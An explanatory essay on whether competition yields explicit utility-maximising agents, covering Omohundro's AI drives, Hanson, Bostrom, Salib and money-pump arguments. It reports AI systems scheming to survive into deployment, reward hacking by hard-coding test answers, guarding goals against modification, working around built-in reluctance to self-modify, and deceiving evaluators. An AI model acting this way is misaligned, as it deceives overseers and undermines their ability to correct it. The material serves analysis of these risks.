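# Does competitive selection produce agents that calculate explicit utility and dispense with affect and reflex?

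## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Some writers on artificial intelligence and on long-run evolution argue that competition favours agents that hold an explicit objective and calculate how to reach it. Here, an agent is anything that selects among actions, such as an animal, a firm or a computer program. In the strongest form of the argument, emotion, habit and reflex are stopgaps that calculation will replace once competition has run long enough.

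The argument has more than one source. According to Riley Harris's *Summary: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, Steve Omohundro held in 2008 that AI will maximise expected utility because any other way of choosing would expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off by its own preferences. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson predicted that our descendants, biological or artificial, would come to know abstractly that they "simply value more descendants", whereas people today have a jumble of habits and desires. These arguments borrow from decision theory, economics and evolutionary biology, which use "maximise" in slightly different senses.

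### Selection

Selection is any process that keeps or copies agents according to their results. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) asks what kinds of agent tend to result from processes such as natural selection, the training of machine-learning systems and selection for economic profitability.

In natural selection, organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variants that leave more descendants become more common. Fitness is an agent's expected success at leaving copies or descendants. In market competition, firms that lose money for long enough close, and profitable firms expand or are imitated. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a short introduction to Wentworth's programme, gives the example of traders who thrive or go bankrupt depending on their results.

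Training an AI system is less like either of these. A program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network's outputs score better. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, which training pushes the system to increase. Training changes how much each part of the network contributes to its behaviour, without anything dying or breeding. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) use the term "cognitive patterns" for computations inside the system that gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. Developers add another round of selection when they scrap some designs and keep others.

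People choose what to reward in an AI system, whereas nobody chose fitness as the standard for living things. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far evolutionary reasoning applies to advanced AI, emphasises this difference. It argues that developers with foresight can select for docility, and that it is unclear whether even a ruthless market would favour selfish systems. A result about one form of selection may therefore not hold for another.

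### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means a more preferred outcome. Most actions have several possible outcomes, and the expected utility of an action is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the formula, here in slightly plainer notation:

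EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), summed over every possible outcome o of action A.

Suppose a forager can reach two patches. Berry bushes yield 100 calories on six days in ten and nothing on the other days. Open ground with scattered seeds yields 50 calories on nine days in ten and nothing on the other days. If utility equals calories, the berries are worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and the seeds 0.9 × 50 = 45, so the forager should choose the berries.

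Suppose the forager is close to starving, so the first 50 calories matter far more than the next 50. Let nothing have utility 0, 50 calories utility 8, and 100 calories utility 10. The berries then have an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the seeds 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the seeds are now the better choice. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order but favor different choices, so most defenders of the theory require a utility function to represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change which choice is better.

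Early utilitarians took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Decision theorists now typically treat it as only a measure of preference, so the word doesn't imply that the agent feels anything, is selfish, or calculates.

### Three foragers

Imagine three foragers living beside these two patches, with different machinery inside them.

A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus, made without comparing outcomes. For example, the reflex forager walks towards red leaves, which the berry bushes have.

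Affect is an internal state that shifts an agent's attention, evaluations and readiness to act. The forager's hunger is an example, and it grows as the forager's reserves fall. When hunger is moderate, the sweet smell of berries is the most attractive thing around, but severe hunger pulls the forager towards any food it can already see. That is usually the seeds, because they lie in the open while the berries hang under leaves. The term "affect" refers only to this function, whether or not the agent feels anything.

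The calculating forager estimates the chance of food at each patch, multiplies it by the calories there, and goes where the result is higher. This is planning, which means choosing among actions by predicting and comparing their consequences.

Real animals also have habits, which are learned responses that a situation triggers because they worked before, without the animal predicting what they will bring now. A forager that started with no leaning either way but found berries often enough might come to walk to the bushes as automatically as the reflex forager does. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information, such as "go where the others are going".

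In an ordinary season, all three foragers visit the berries every day. They eat the same amount and, other things equal, leave the same number of descendants. Because selection acts on results, it can't favor one forager over another until their surroundings change and their results differ.

| Season | Reflex forager | Hungry forager | Calculating forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | berries | berries | berries |
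| Berries fail (food on 3 days in 10) | berries | berries, then seeds when its reserves run low | seeds, once it has the new odds |
| Hard winter (a day without food is fatal) | berries | seeds | berries |

When the berries fail, their expected yield drops to 30 calories, compared with 45 for the seeds, and the calculating forager has the advantage, but it is at a disadvantage in the hard winter.

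The energy used in thinking also affects which forager does better. Suppose that predicting and comparing uses five calories a day. In an ordinary year, the calculating forager nets 55 calories a day and the reflex forager nets 60. In a year when the berries fail, the calculating forager nets 40 and the reflex forager nets 30. If a share f of years are bad, the calculating forager averages more calories when 55 − 15f > 60 − 30f, or when more than one year in three is bad. The reflex forager does better if bad years are rarer than that.

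Psychologists use a similar method to test whether an animal is acting from habit or taking account of what a reward is worth to it now. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) describes the usual experiment, in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food. At this stage, both kinds of behaviour look the same. The experimenter then lets the rats eat that food until they have had enough, and returns them to the lever with the food supply switched off so that they can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that now presses less is taking account of the food's lower value, while one that goes on pressing is acting from habit.

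Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, distinguish planning from habit by what each computes. Planning builds a tree of possible actions and the states they lead to, then adds up the value along each branch. As the tree deepens, the demands on working memory soon become unrealistic. Habit, on their account, instead uses values that the animal has learned from experience and stored. Looking these up takes little computation, but they go out of date when the world changes, and only new experience corrects them.

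### Three readings of the claim

"Competition produces utility maximisers" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before.

On the **as-if reading**, the survivors choose as if they were maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside them. All three foragers pass this test in an ordinary season. So do salmon, an example the philosopher Kim Sterelny uses in *From fitness to utility*. Many salmon put everything into one breeding effort and die, which suits a fish whose river journey is so dangerous that it would rarely get a second attempt. Sterelny attributes this fit to generations of selection rather than calculation by the individual fish, and suspects that salmon would not spread out their breeding even if the streams became safe. Sterelny adds that few economists who defend the rational-agent model see it as a description of how agents think. They use it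 to describe the choices agents make in familiar, repeated, important situations.

The as-if reading can be tested only if it names the quantity being maximised, such as calories, profit or descendants. Without a named quantity, any behaviour satisfies it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) points out that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that ranks exactly that history above every other. When the named quantity is fitness, maximisation is not guaranteed. Birch (2015) concludes that it may be a mistake to seek universal maximisation principles from theory alone, and recommends looking for conditional principles and showing that their conditions held for particular traits.

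The **explicit reading** adds that the survivors represent their objective and choose actions by calculating how well each one serves it. Only the calculating forager fits this reading. Neither observed choices from an ordinary season nor the theorems that derive a utility function from orderly preferences can establish that an agent calculates this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers object that an agent can be represented as having a utility function without actually having one. They note that the same agent can also be described as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximise expected utility.

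An animal can act as if it valued some things over others without representing their value. Sea slugs, for example, eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if they did not release a hormone during laying that shuts down feeding. An observer could write down a utility function that gives the eggs a low score, but *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) observes that laying suppresses feeding without anything in the slug representing the eggs as poor food. Spurrett thinks evolution often does produce real inner rankings of actions, but only where the benefits outweigh the demands of building and running them and where selection can reach such a design. Even these rankings fall short of the explicit reading, since an animal can attach a value to an action without representing a goal or forecasting a result.

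Classical results show that one can build an optimal controller around a model of the world, but not that a good controller must contain one. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, an agent must carry predictive information about its surroundings to perform well on average across a family of prediction tasks. This gives some support to the explicit reading, since planning needs predictions. But an agent may still predict well without representing a utility function and trying to maximise it.

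The **replacement reading** says that affect and reflex disappear and that calculation determines every action. Proving the explicit reading would not prove this one, because a forager can calculate where to eat and still leap back from a snake before calculating anything. Spurrett suggests that some actions are so urgent or important that it makes evolutionary sense for them to be unconditional, and offers an infant's first feeding movements as a candidate.

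Affect may also supply some of the inputs to the calculation. In the models that Dolan and Dayan review, the utility of an outcome depends on the animal's present motivation, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. Without thirst, the planner would lose some of its information about what to plan for. Nayebi's theorems are also evidence against the replacement reading. They show that an agent facing a mixture of task regimes can perform well only if it keeps lasting internal variables that track which regime it is in. These variables resemble some of the functional components of emotion. The resemblance isn't evidence of feeling, but it bears on the replacement reading, which is a claim about function. Defenders of that reading need evidence that calculation does better at every job affect and reflex now do, even after counting the resources it uses, and that selection has both the variants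 and the time to remove affect and reflex.

### What selection favours and what the agent values

In the hard winter, berries still yield 60 calories on average and seeds 45, so the calculating forager, which maximises calories, correctly chooses berries. But a day without food is now fatal, so fitness depends on the chance of finding any food, which is 0.6 for berries and 0.9 for seeds. If the days are independent, about 35 in every hundred seed-eaters survive ten days, compared with fewer than one in a hundred berry-eaters. The explicit maximiser dies out because it maximises average calories when selection depends on avoiding a day without food.

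In every form of selection, what is favoured is distinct from what the agent itself aims at, if it aims at anything. Natural selection favours fitness, a market favours profit, and training favours reward. Sterelny's human example is the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa. !Kung women plan to have, say, well-fed and well-behaved children, not to maximise the number of their surviving grandchildren. In their circumstances, success at raising such children goes along with fitness. A founder may likewise run a company for prestige, and the company will last as long as pursuing prestige happens to make money. Hanson in effect predicts that this gap between what is favoured and what agents aim at will close, because an agent that values descendants directly should cope better with varied surroundings than one with a list of substitutes.

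### Why this matters for predicting AI

Harris presents the attraction of Omohundro's argument as a fairly direct way to forecast the behaviour of AI systems that nobody has built yet. This would work if advanced systems were bound to maximise expected utility and people could predict what such maximisers do. The as-if reading alone supports few forecasts, because agents that behave alike in training can behave differently afterwards.

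Mallen and Shlegeris consider a coding system trained by reinforcement learning and identify three kinds of motivation that could do about equally well in training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or the influence that comes from being selected, for its own sake. A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power, and scores well to survive into deployment. A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the user, that together happen to earn full marks. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network contains a corresponding part, so theirs is also an as-if description, though it covers situations beyond training.

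This difference affects how one interprets reward hacking, where a system earns reward by means its developers did not intend, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen argues that a coherent reward-seeker would look for new and creative routes to reward as it grew more capable, possibly including manipulating people. A system that hacks its tests because of a bundle of drives fitted to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. Mallen also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection affects its motives, which might turn out to be the main influence on them.

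## How does the argument for explicit maximisers run?

The best-known argument for explicit maximisers concerns AI systems that can inspect and rewrite themselves. Steve Omohundro, who worked on such systems at a company called Self-Aware Systems, developed it in a paper and several talks in 2007 and 2008. Robin Hanson came to a similar conclusion by thinking about long-run evolution, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what competition might remove along the way. None of the three defends every step, but their claims fit together as follows:

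1. Agents need limited resources, and an agent that wastes them by its own standards does worse than one that doesn't.
2. Any agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will waste resources in some possible situation.
3. Rivals look for such flaws, so markets and natural selection remove the ones that rivals currently exploit.
4. An AI that can modify itself will also remove flaws that nobody exploits yet, as long as the repair is worth what it costs.
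5. Such an AI will write its goals down as an explicit utility function, so that later versions of it keep serving them.
6. In varied surroundings, an agent with one abstract goal does better than an agent with a bundle of habits and desires.
7. Competition removes whatever does not help an agent to spread, emotion and habit included, unless somebody changes what helps.

Premises 1 to 3 show at most that selection produces agents that act as if they maximised something. Premises 4 to 6 add an explicit goal, and only premise 7 directly addresses whether affect and reflex disappear.

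### From exploited flaws to written goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, gives the reasoning in its easiest form to follow. An agent might prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive round the loop, using up time and fuel without improving its position by its own preferences. A rival that notices the loop can profit from it. Other agents accept bets individually that together guarantee them a loss. Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics to conclude that an agent avoids all such losses only if it acts as if it maximised expected utility.

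Competition creates pressure to fix these flaws, but only the ones that come up. In an earlier lecture, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If its ancestors had lived among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Evolution would then have fixed the flaw by producing birds that ignore bumpers, which a bird can do without calculating anything.

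A self-improving AI is supposed to differ because it looks ahead. It examines its own structure, considers every weakness it might have, and removes those it has the resources to remove. Omohundro expects any sufficiently powerful system to do this, whether its builders started from neural networks, theorem provers or evolved programs.

The same foresight leads a system to make its goals explicit. An early system's goals may be buried in its code. A system that can predict the effects of its actions can also predict that its later versions will modify themselves, and that they will serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a chance mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. To prevent that, the agent should store its utility function explicitly and guard it. Omohundro allows a few exceptions.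 For instance, an agent might delete parts of a large utility function that it never expects to use, or add a desire to retaliate to deter attackers.

Omohundro considers whether developers could block all this by giving the AI something like an emotion. He imagines a system that feels sick at the thought of changing its own code, and replies that it would treat the nausea as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to run the changed program. This is as close as these talks come to the replacement reading, and it covers only affect that gets in the way of the agent's goals. In the earlier lecture, he also argues that an efficient system shifts resources between its parts until a little more of any part would help equally. This points the other way, because such a system would keep a reflex wherever the reflex did a job well enough using fewer resources than calculation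 would.

The argument also applies only to systems that already plan, because Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The reflex forager, which walks towards red leaves whatever happens, has no goal that a rewrite could serve and no way to predict what a rewrite would do. Something else, such as natural selection or a team of developers, has to produce a planner first.

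### Would descendants value descendants?

Hanson's prediction in *On Evolved Values* does not require agents to modify themselves. Human brains can already think abstractly, and what evolution selects for has a short description, so a mind could in principle hold it as a goal. Hanson expects minds to adopt this goal under almost any social order. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours pleasing the mob as a means to having descendants. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours winning influence over it. Even if whole communities reproduce as units, Hanson expects them to value the reproduction of the unit and its parts.

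But selection can also raise the number of descendants in other ways. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asks what would happen if technology and society froze in their present state. People might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control, or a culture that forbids birth control might spread faster than any gene. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that sees high fertility as a divine blessing and whose women have nine children on average. Of these routes, only the direct desire involves the goal that Hanson describes.

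Hanson favours the abstract goal because surroundings vary. An aversion to contraceptive pills does nothing against a new way to avoid having children, whereas someone who wants descendants will see the problem at once. The size of this advantage depends on how often old rules fail and how well the agent can work out what to do instead.

The legal scholar Peter Salib doubts that agents can work out what to do from the goal of having descendants. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he observes that thinking about one's eventual descendants is little help in planning a morning, whereas thinking about food quickly suggests what to do. Agents that settle early on manageable goals may therefore keep an advantage. A defender of Hanson could answer that a planner can want descendants and treat food as a means. Even so, the food goal would settle most of the planner's daily choices, and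 the abstract goal would matter only when eating did not serve reproduction.

It is also unclear what "valuing more descendants" amounts to. Hanson sets aside as a detail whether agents should treat a risk that all descendants share differently from separate risks to each. In a model by Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, that detail decides which lineages survive. Each individual chooses action a or action b. In some generations only those who chose a have offspring, and in the others only those who chose b do. Let p be the probability that a is the successful action, m the number of offspring that success brings, and f the share of a lineage that chooses a. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then

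log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f equals p.

Suppose p is 0.6 and m is 3. An individual that wanted the most offspring on average would always choose a, and could expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 offspring. An individual that chose a six times in ten could expect 1.56. But a lineage that always chooses a dies out in the first generation in which b is the successful action, while the lineage that mixes its choices grows by about 53% a generation in the long run. An explicit maximiser would also mix its choices if its goal were exactly the long-run growth of its whole lineage. A creature without any goal could do the same if it inherited a tendency to choose a at random six times in ten.

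Hanson later changed part of the prediction. In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to present the rest of the mind well to outsiders. Some inner part of a highly evolved agent would still know that it wants long-run evolutionary influence, but its conscious mind would profess other values, both to impress others and to show which allies it stands with. Agents in different coalitions would profess different values. Hanson adds that people tend to feel their sacred values rather than reason about them, so on the revised view something like emotion could survive as part of the display. Agents would have less room for such display where others could watch their decisions closely, because a gap between professed and actual values would look like hypocrisy.

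### What might competition remove?

Bostrom's two scenarios are the main source for the idea that competition removes features from minds. In the first, people have copied their brains into computers as "uploads", which rent abilities such as arithmetic and language from different firms and hire an executive module to manage their affairs. More efficient rivals outcompete uploads that insist on doing their own thinking. Eventually the economy may contain intricate, intelligent structures but nobody who is conscious. In the second, the workers remain conscious, but non-stop drudgery is the fittest way to live, and humour, love, games and art disappear.

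Neither scenario amounts to the loss of affect in the functional sense. Bostrom is concerned with consciousness and with activities that people value for their own sake. The modules for sale in the first scenario might include effective reflexes, and a worker in the second might be motivated by fear of falling behind.

Many animals put effort into displays that are useful because a weak individual could not spare the effort. Bostrom asks whether art and play might survive for this reason, but he is sceptical. Many natural displays serve to attract mates, and minds that copy themselves need no mates. Direct inspection may also come to take fewer resources than display, just as professional lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. If Bostrom is right about inspection, Hanson's press secretary would also be less useful.

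Bostrom proposes changing what competition rewards. A society could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind it wants to keep. Bostrom thinks the market alone would probably not be enough, because more efficient agents might seize others' property or capture their governments, values might drift over generations, and everyone might wait for someone else to pay for preserving valued ways of life. A single country that handicapped its economy with such taxes and subsidies would lose ground to countries that did not. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could steer evolution for long. That might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a universally shared moral code.

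Hanson agrees that escaping the process would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, but he thinks such a government would be worse than the process, because a civilisation that stopped changing might slowly rot. Bostrom acknowledges a similar danger, that an oppressive world regime could become permanent. He does not claim that either scenario is likely, but aims to undermine the confidence that evolution will go well by default. His paper therefore supports premise 7 only as a possibility.

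### Would an AI rewrite itself in this way?

Critics of Omohundro accept that an AI could turn itself into an explicit maximiser but doubt that most would, partly because the change may cost more than it saves. If a flaw loses an agent a dollar a year in bad trades, and finding and fixing it would take a hundred dollars' worth of computing, an agent that expects to run for ten years should leave the flaw alone. People are often in this position. They buy overpriced extended warranties, but few fall for the same trick repeatedly until they are ruined. An AI as hard to exploit as a careful shopper would gain little from overhauling its mind. It also could not get the full benefit, since no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every action open to it.

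The overhaul would also be risky. An agent with a jumble of values might leave one out when writing its utility function. The resulting maximiser would sacrifice any amount of the missing value for the smallest gain in what the function includes, and it would have no reason to put the value back. Omohundro's premise that agents protect their goals therefore counts against the conclusion, because it gives such an agent a reason not to become an explicit maximiser.

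Salib develops the same worry into a general argument that capable AIs would avoid improving themselves. Salib says that words such as "fear" and "want" are metaphors here for how a goal-directed system would act. Training strengthens whatever goes along with a high score, so an AI trained to make paper clips may have ended up valuing the bending of metal rather than paper clips as such. Suppose it then trains a more capable successor with the same scoring rule, and the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but to the first AI it is a powerful competitor for metal.

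This is called goal misgeneralisation. A system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key made sense. When experimenters put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

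An AI may be unable to write its goals down, which is a difficulty for Omohundro's argument. It could copy out the scoring rule its developers used, but that rule may not be what it values. Its actual goals would be spread across billions of numbers in its network, in a form that neither people nor the AI can yet read.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger of a more capable system, improving itself, and giving a successor the goals it chooses. He expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can grasp the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI chosen goals. AI progress would then stall at roughly human level for as long as the AIs' preferences prevailed.

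The prediction requires nearly every capable AI to refrain from improving itself, since one that didn't would pull ahead of the rest. Salib replies that the first such systems would be few, and that programs might reassure one another by revealing their code. The argument is also weaker for limited changes, such as faster hardware, than for training a new mind. Some systems already modify themselves. Lo and Zhao mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones, and AIDE², a research agent that repeatedly does the same. Neither tests Salib's view well, because researchers built both to modify themselves and the argument applies only to systems that have some model of their own goals.

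If an AI does rewrite itself, it will improve by whatever test it uses to compare variants, and Lo and Zhao's model describes what happens when that test is wrong. They compare ordinary natural selection with a process in which agents generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the agents learn well enough, the self-directed process adapts faster, and generating more variants speeds it up further. When the evaluation has the wrong target, extra search only brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. In the example above, agents whose test led them to choose a nine times in ten, rather than six, would grow by about 12% a generation instead of 53%, however skilfully they searched. Natural selection acts on real results, so it can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. A self-improving AI can therefore fail for the same reason as the calculating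 forager in the hard winter, because it maximises the wrong quantity.

### Is AI development the right kind of selection?

Premises about competition apply to AI only if AI systems undergo the kind of selection those premises assume. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI systems selfish and eager for power. Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. AI systems in a competitive market satisfy all three.

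Boudry and Friederich reply that pedigree dogs satisfy these conditions too. Breeders have selected many dogs for gentleness and obedience, killing or refusing to breed the aggressive ones. They have also produced fighting dogs, so the result depends on what the breeder wants. AI systems are domesticated in this sense as long as people decide which of them to copy and which to scrap. AI development also differs from the standard biological case because companies borrow one another's ideas, which mixes lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design instead of waiting for small mutations to add up.

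*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly concludes that selecting AI systems for usefulness to their users tends to make them submissive and flattering rather than domineering. Both works are about selfishness and domination, not how an agent reaches its decisions, but the same reasoning applies. If developers choose which systems survive, they will get explicit maximisers where those serve them best, and quick, habit-like systems where those are cheaper or easier to trust.

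Domestication can break down. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. They call this "going feral". In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Szentes (2024) describes a less dramatic route, using an economic model where AI systems reproduce by creating or training new ones. The version that spreads fastest comes to dominate, so even an AI that does its job efficiently is not fully aligned unless the systems it promotes are also aligned. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that serves people and behaviour that serves the AI lineage. The helpful behaviour persists only if AI lineages still depend on human support and people direct that support accurately enough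 to the systems that help them.

A self-improving AI fits neither picture well. Boudry and Friederich point out that an AI that plans its own changes is no more subject to blind selection than dogs in a breeder's kennel, because its changes follow the goals it already has. Competition becomes important again if there are many such systems and some spread faster than others, but even then it is uncertain whether the fittest designs win.

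The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out when they do. In each generation, the average fitness of a population changes by

(variance of fitness ÷ average fitness) + (average change in fitness between parent and offspring),

where the second term gives more weight to parents with more offspring. If half the population has fitness 1 and half has fitness 2, the average is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, so selection alone raises the average by about 0.17. In the idealised case where offspring are exact copies, the second term is zero and average fitness never falls. AI systems that design their successors may change them drastically, so the second term can be large and can have either sign. If the successors in this example were on average 0.3 less fit than their parents, average fitness would fall despite the selection.

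In Harris's model, people control fitness by deciding how much computing each program's descendants receive, but they do not control what successors a program designs. Fitness can therefore decline indefinitely. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants identical to itself, fitness settles at the highest level the lineage can reach. Even this result does not support the explicit reading. The model assigns no goals to the programs, and Harris considers it unhelpful to do so here, since a program's successors follow mechanically from its code. The population ends up maximising the support it gets from people. If capability and deceiving evaluators both win a program more support, selection increases both. Harris suggests that evaluating programs with objective tests rather than human judgment would reduce this danger.

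### Which premises still need testing?

These objections narrow the argument without refuting it. An AI that plans well, can read its own goals and faces rivals able to exploit its mistakes would have reason to move in the direction Omohundro describes. How many agents are like that, and how far they would go, depends on claims that need evidence of their own:

- A rival can drain resources from any agent that does not maximise expected utility.
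- Markets really do eliminate the firms and traders that fail to maximise.
- Natural selection tends towards animals that represent fitness and calculate how to increase it, given enough time.
- Calculation outperforms reflex and habit after counting the time, energy and information it uses.
- Training by reward produces networks that plan towards an objective rather than networks that learn shortcuts.
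- Affect does nothing for an agent that calculation could not do as well or better.
- Emotional agents lose when they compete directly with calculating ones.
- The preferences of AI systems become more consistent as the systems become more capable.

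## Must an agent maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation?

Omohundro's argument depends on the mathematical premise that an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility will, in some possible situation, give up resources for nothing. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences meet four conditions. Later writers tried to work out how a rival could profit from an agent that breaks each condition. Their arguments, unlike the theorem, have gaps, and the most disputed gap concerns a condition that Omohundro took for granted.

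### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences between prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 60% chance of berries and a 40% chance of nothing. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The conditions, or axioms, are as follows, in the form that the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) uses in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*:

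- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare everything with everything else.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some p and q strictly between 0 and 1 make pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up B for a high enough chance of A, but not for a very low one.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third thing into both options does not change which is better.

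An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher expected utility. One such function assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The nearly starving forager described earlier had utilities of 0, 8 and 10 for no food, 50 calories and 100 calories, which rescale to 0, 0.8 and 1. It would therefore be indifferent between a certain 50 calories and an 80% chance of 100 calories with nothing otherwise.

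An observer who has one number for each outcome can predict the agent's choice between any two of infinitely many gambles. The theorem is not about money, rivals or losses. It also does not imply that an agent should maximise anything, since the utility function only summarises preferences that were already orderly.

People often break independence. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of a million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in each option, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

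### How a money pump works

Suppose an agent prefers a pear to an apple, a quince to a pear, and an apple to a quince, and would pay more than a cent for each swap. It starts with an apple and a dollar. A trader offers it a pear in exchange for the apple and one cent, and the agent accepts. It then pays a cent to swap the pear for a quince, and another to swap the quince for an apple. It has its apple back and 97 cents. After 99 trades in total, it has an apple and one cent, although it would rather have an apple and a dollar.

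This agent considers each offer on its own, but an agent that looks ahead can do better. Suppose it knows that the trader will make only these three offers and will leave after any refusal. It would accept the third offer, so it knows that accepting the second would leave it with an apple and 97 cents. It prefers a pear and 99 cents, so it refuses the second offer. Its preferences are still circular, but it ends up with something it prefers to what it had at the start.

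More elaborate money pumps exploit agents that know every offer in advance. According to Bales, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has given one for continuity.

Transitivity rules out more than cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers a quince to a pear and a pear to an apple, but is indifferent between a quince and an apple. It pays two cents in total to trade its apple for a pear and then the pear for a quince. The trader then offers an apple plus one cent for the quince. The extra cent breaks the tie, so the agent accepts and ends up with an apple again, one cent poorer than it began. This money pump can fail if the agent cannot compare quinces with apples, because an extra cent may then not be enough to make it prefer the apple.

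### Must an agent be able to rank everything?

Writers on AI had claimed that theorems prove an agent must act like an expected-utility maximiser or risk following a dominated strategy. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no such theorem exists. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off than an available alternative in some respect it cares about, and better off in none.

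Thornley examined the results these writers cite. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies, and neither does a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments identify sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain the agent's degrees of belief, not what it wants. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley argued that Omohundro's own derivation overlooks completeness by assuming that an agent without circular preferences can rank every pair of options.

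An agent that always chooses when it must can still have incomplete preferences, because it can lack a preference in two ways. One is indifference, which is compatible with completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer either pile once a dollar is added to it. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

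Philosophers disagree about how much this test reveals. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such a small change exposes incompleteness, and conclude that the test need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally.

Gaps seem to expose an agent to losses. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up a dollar poorer than if it had kept A. Unlike the agent with circular preferences, it can refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposed that the agent never choose an option worse than one it turned down earlier. If it follows this policy after giving up A for B, it refuses A− and keeps the album.

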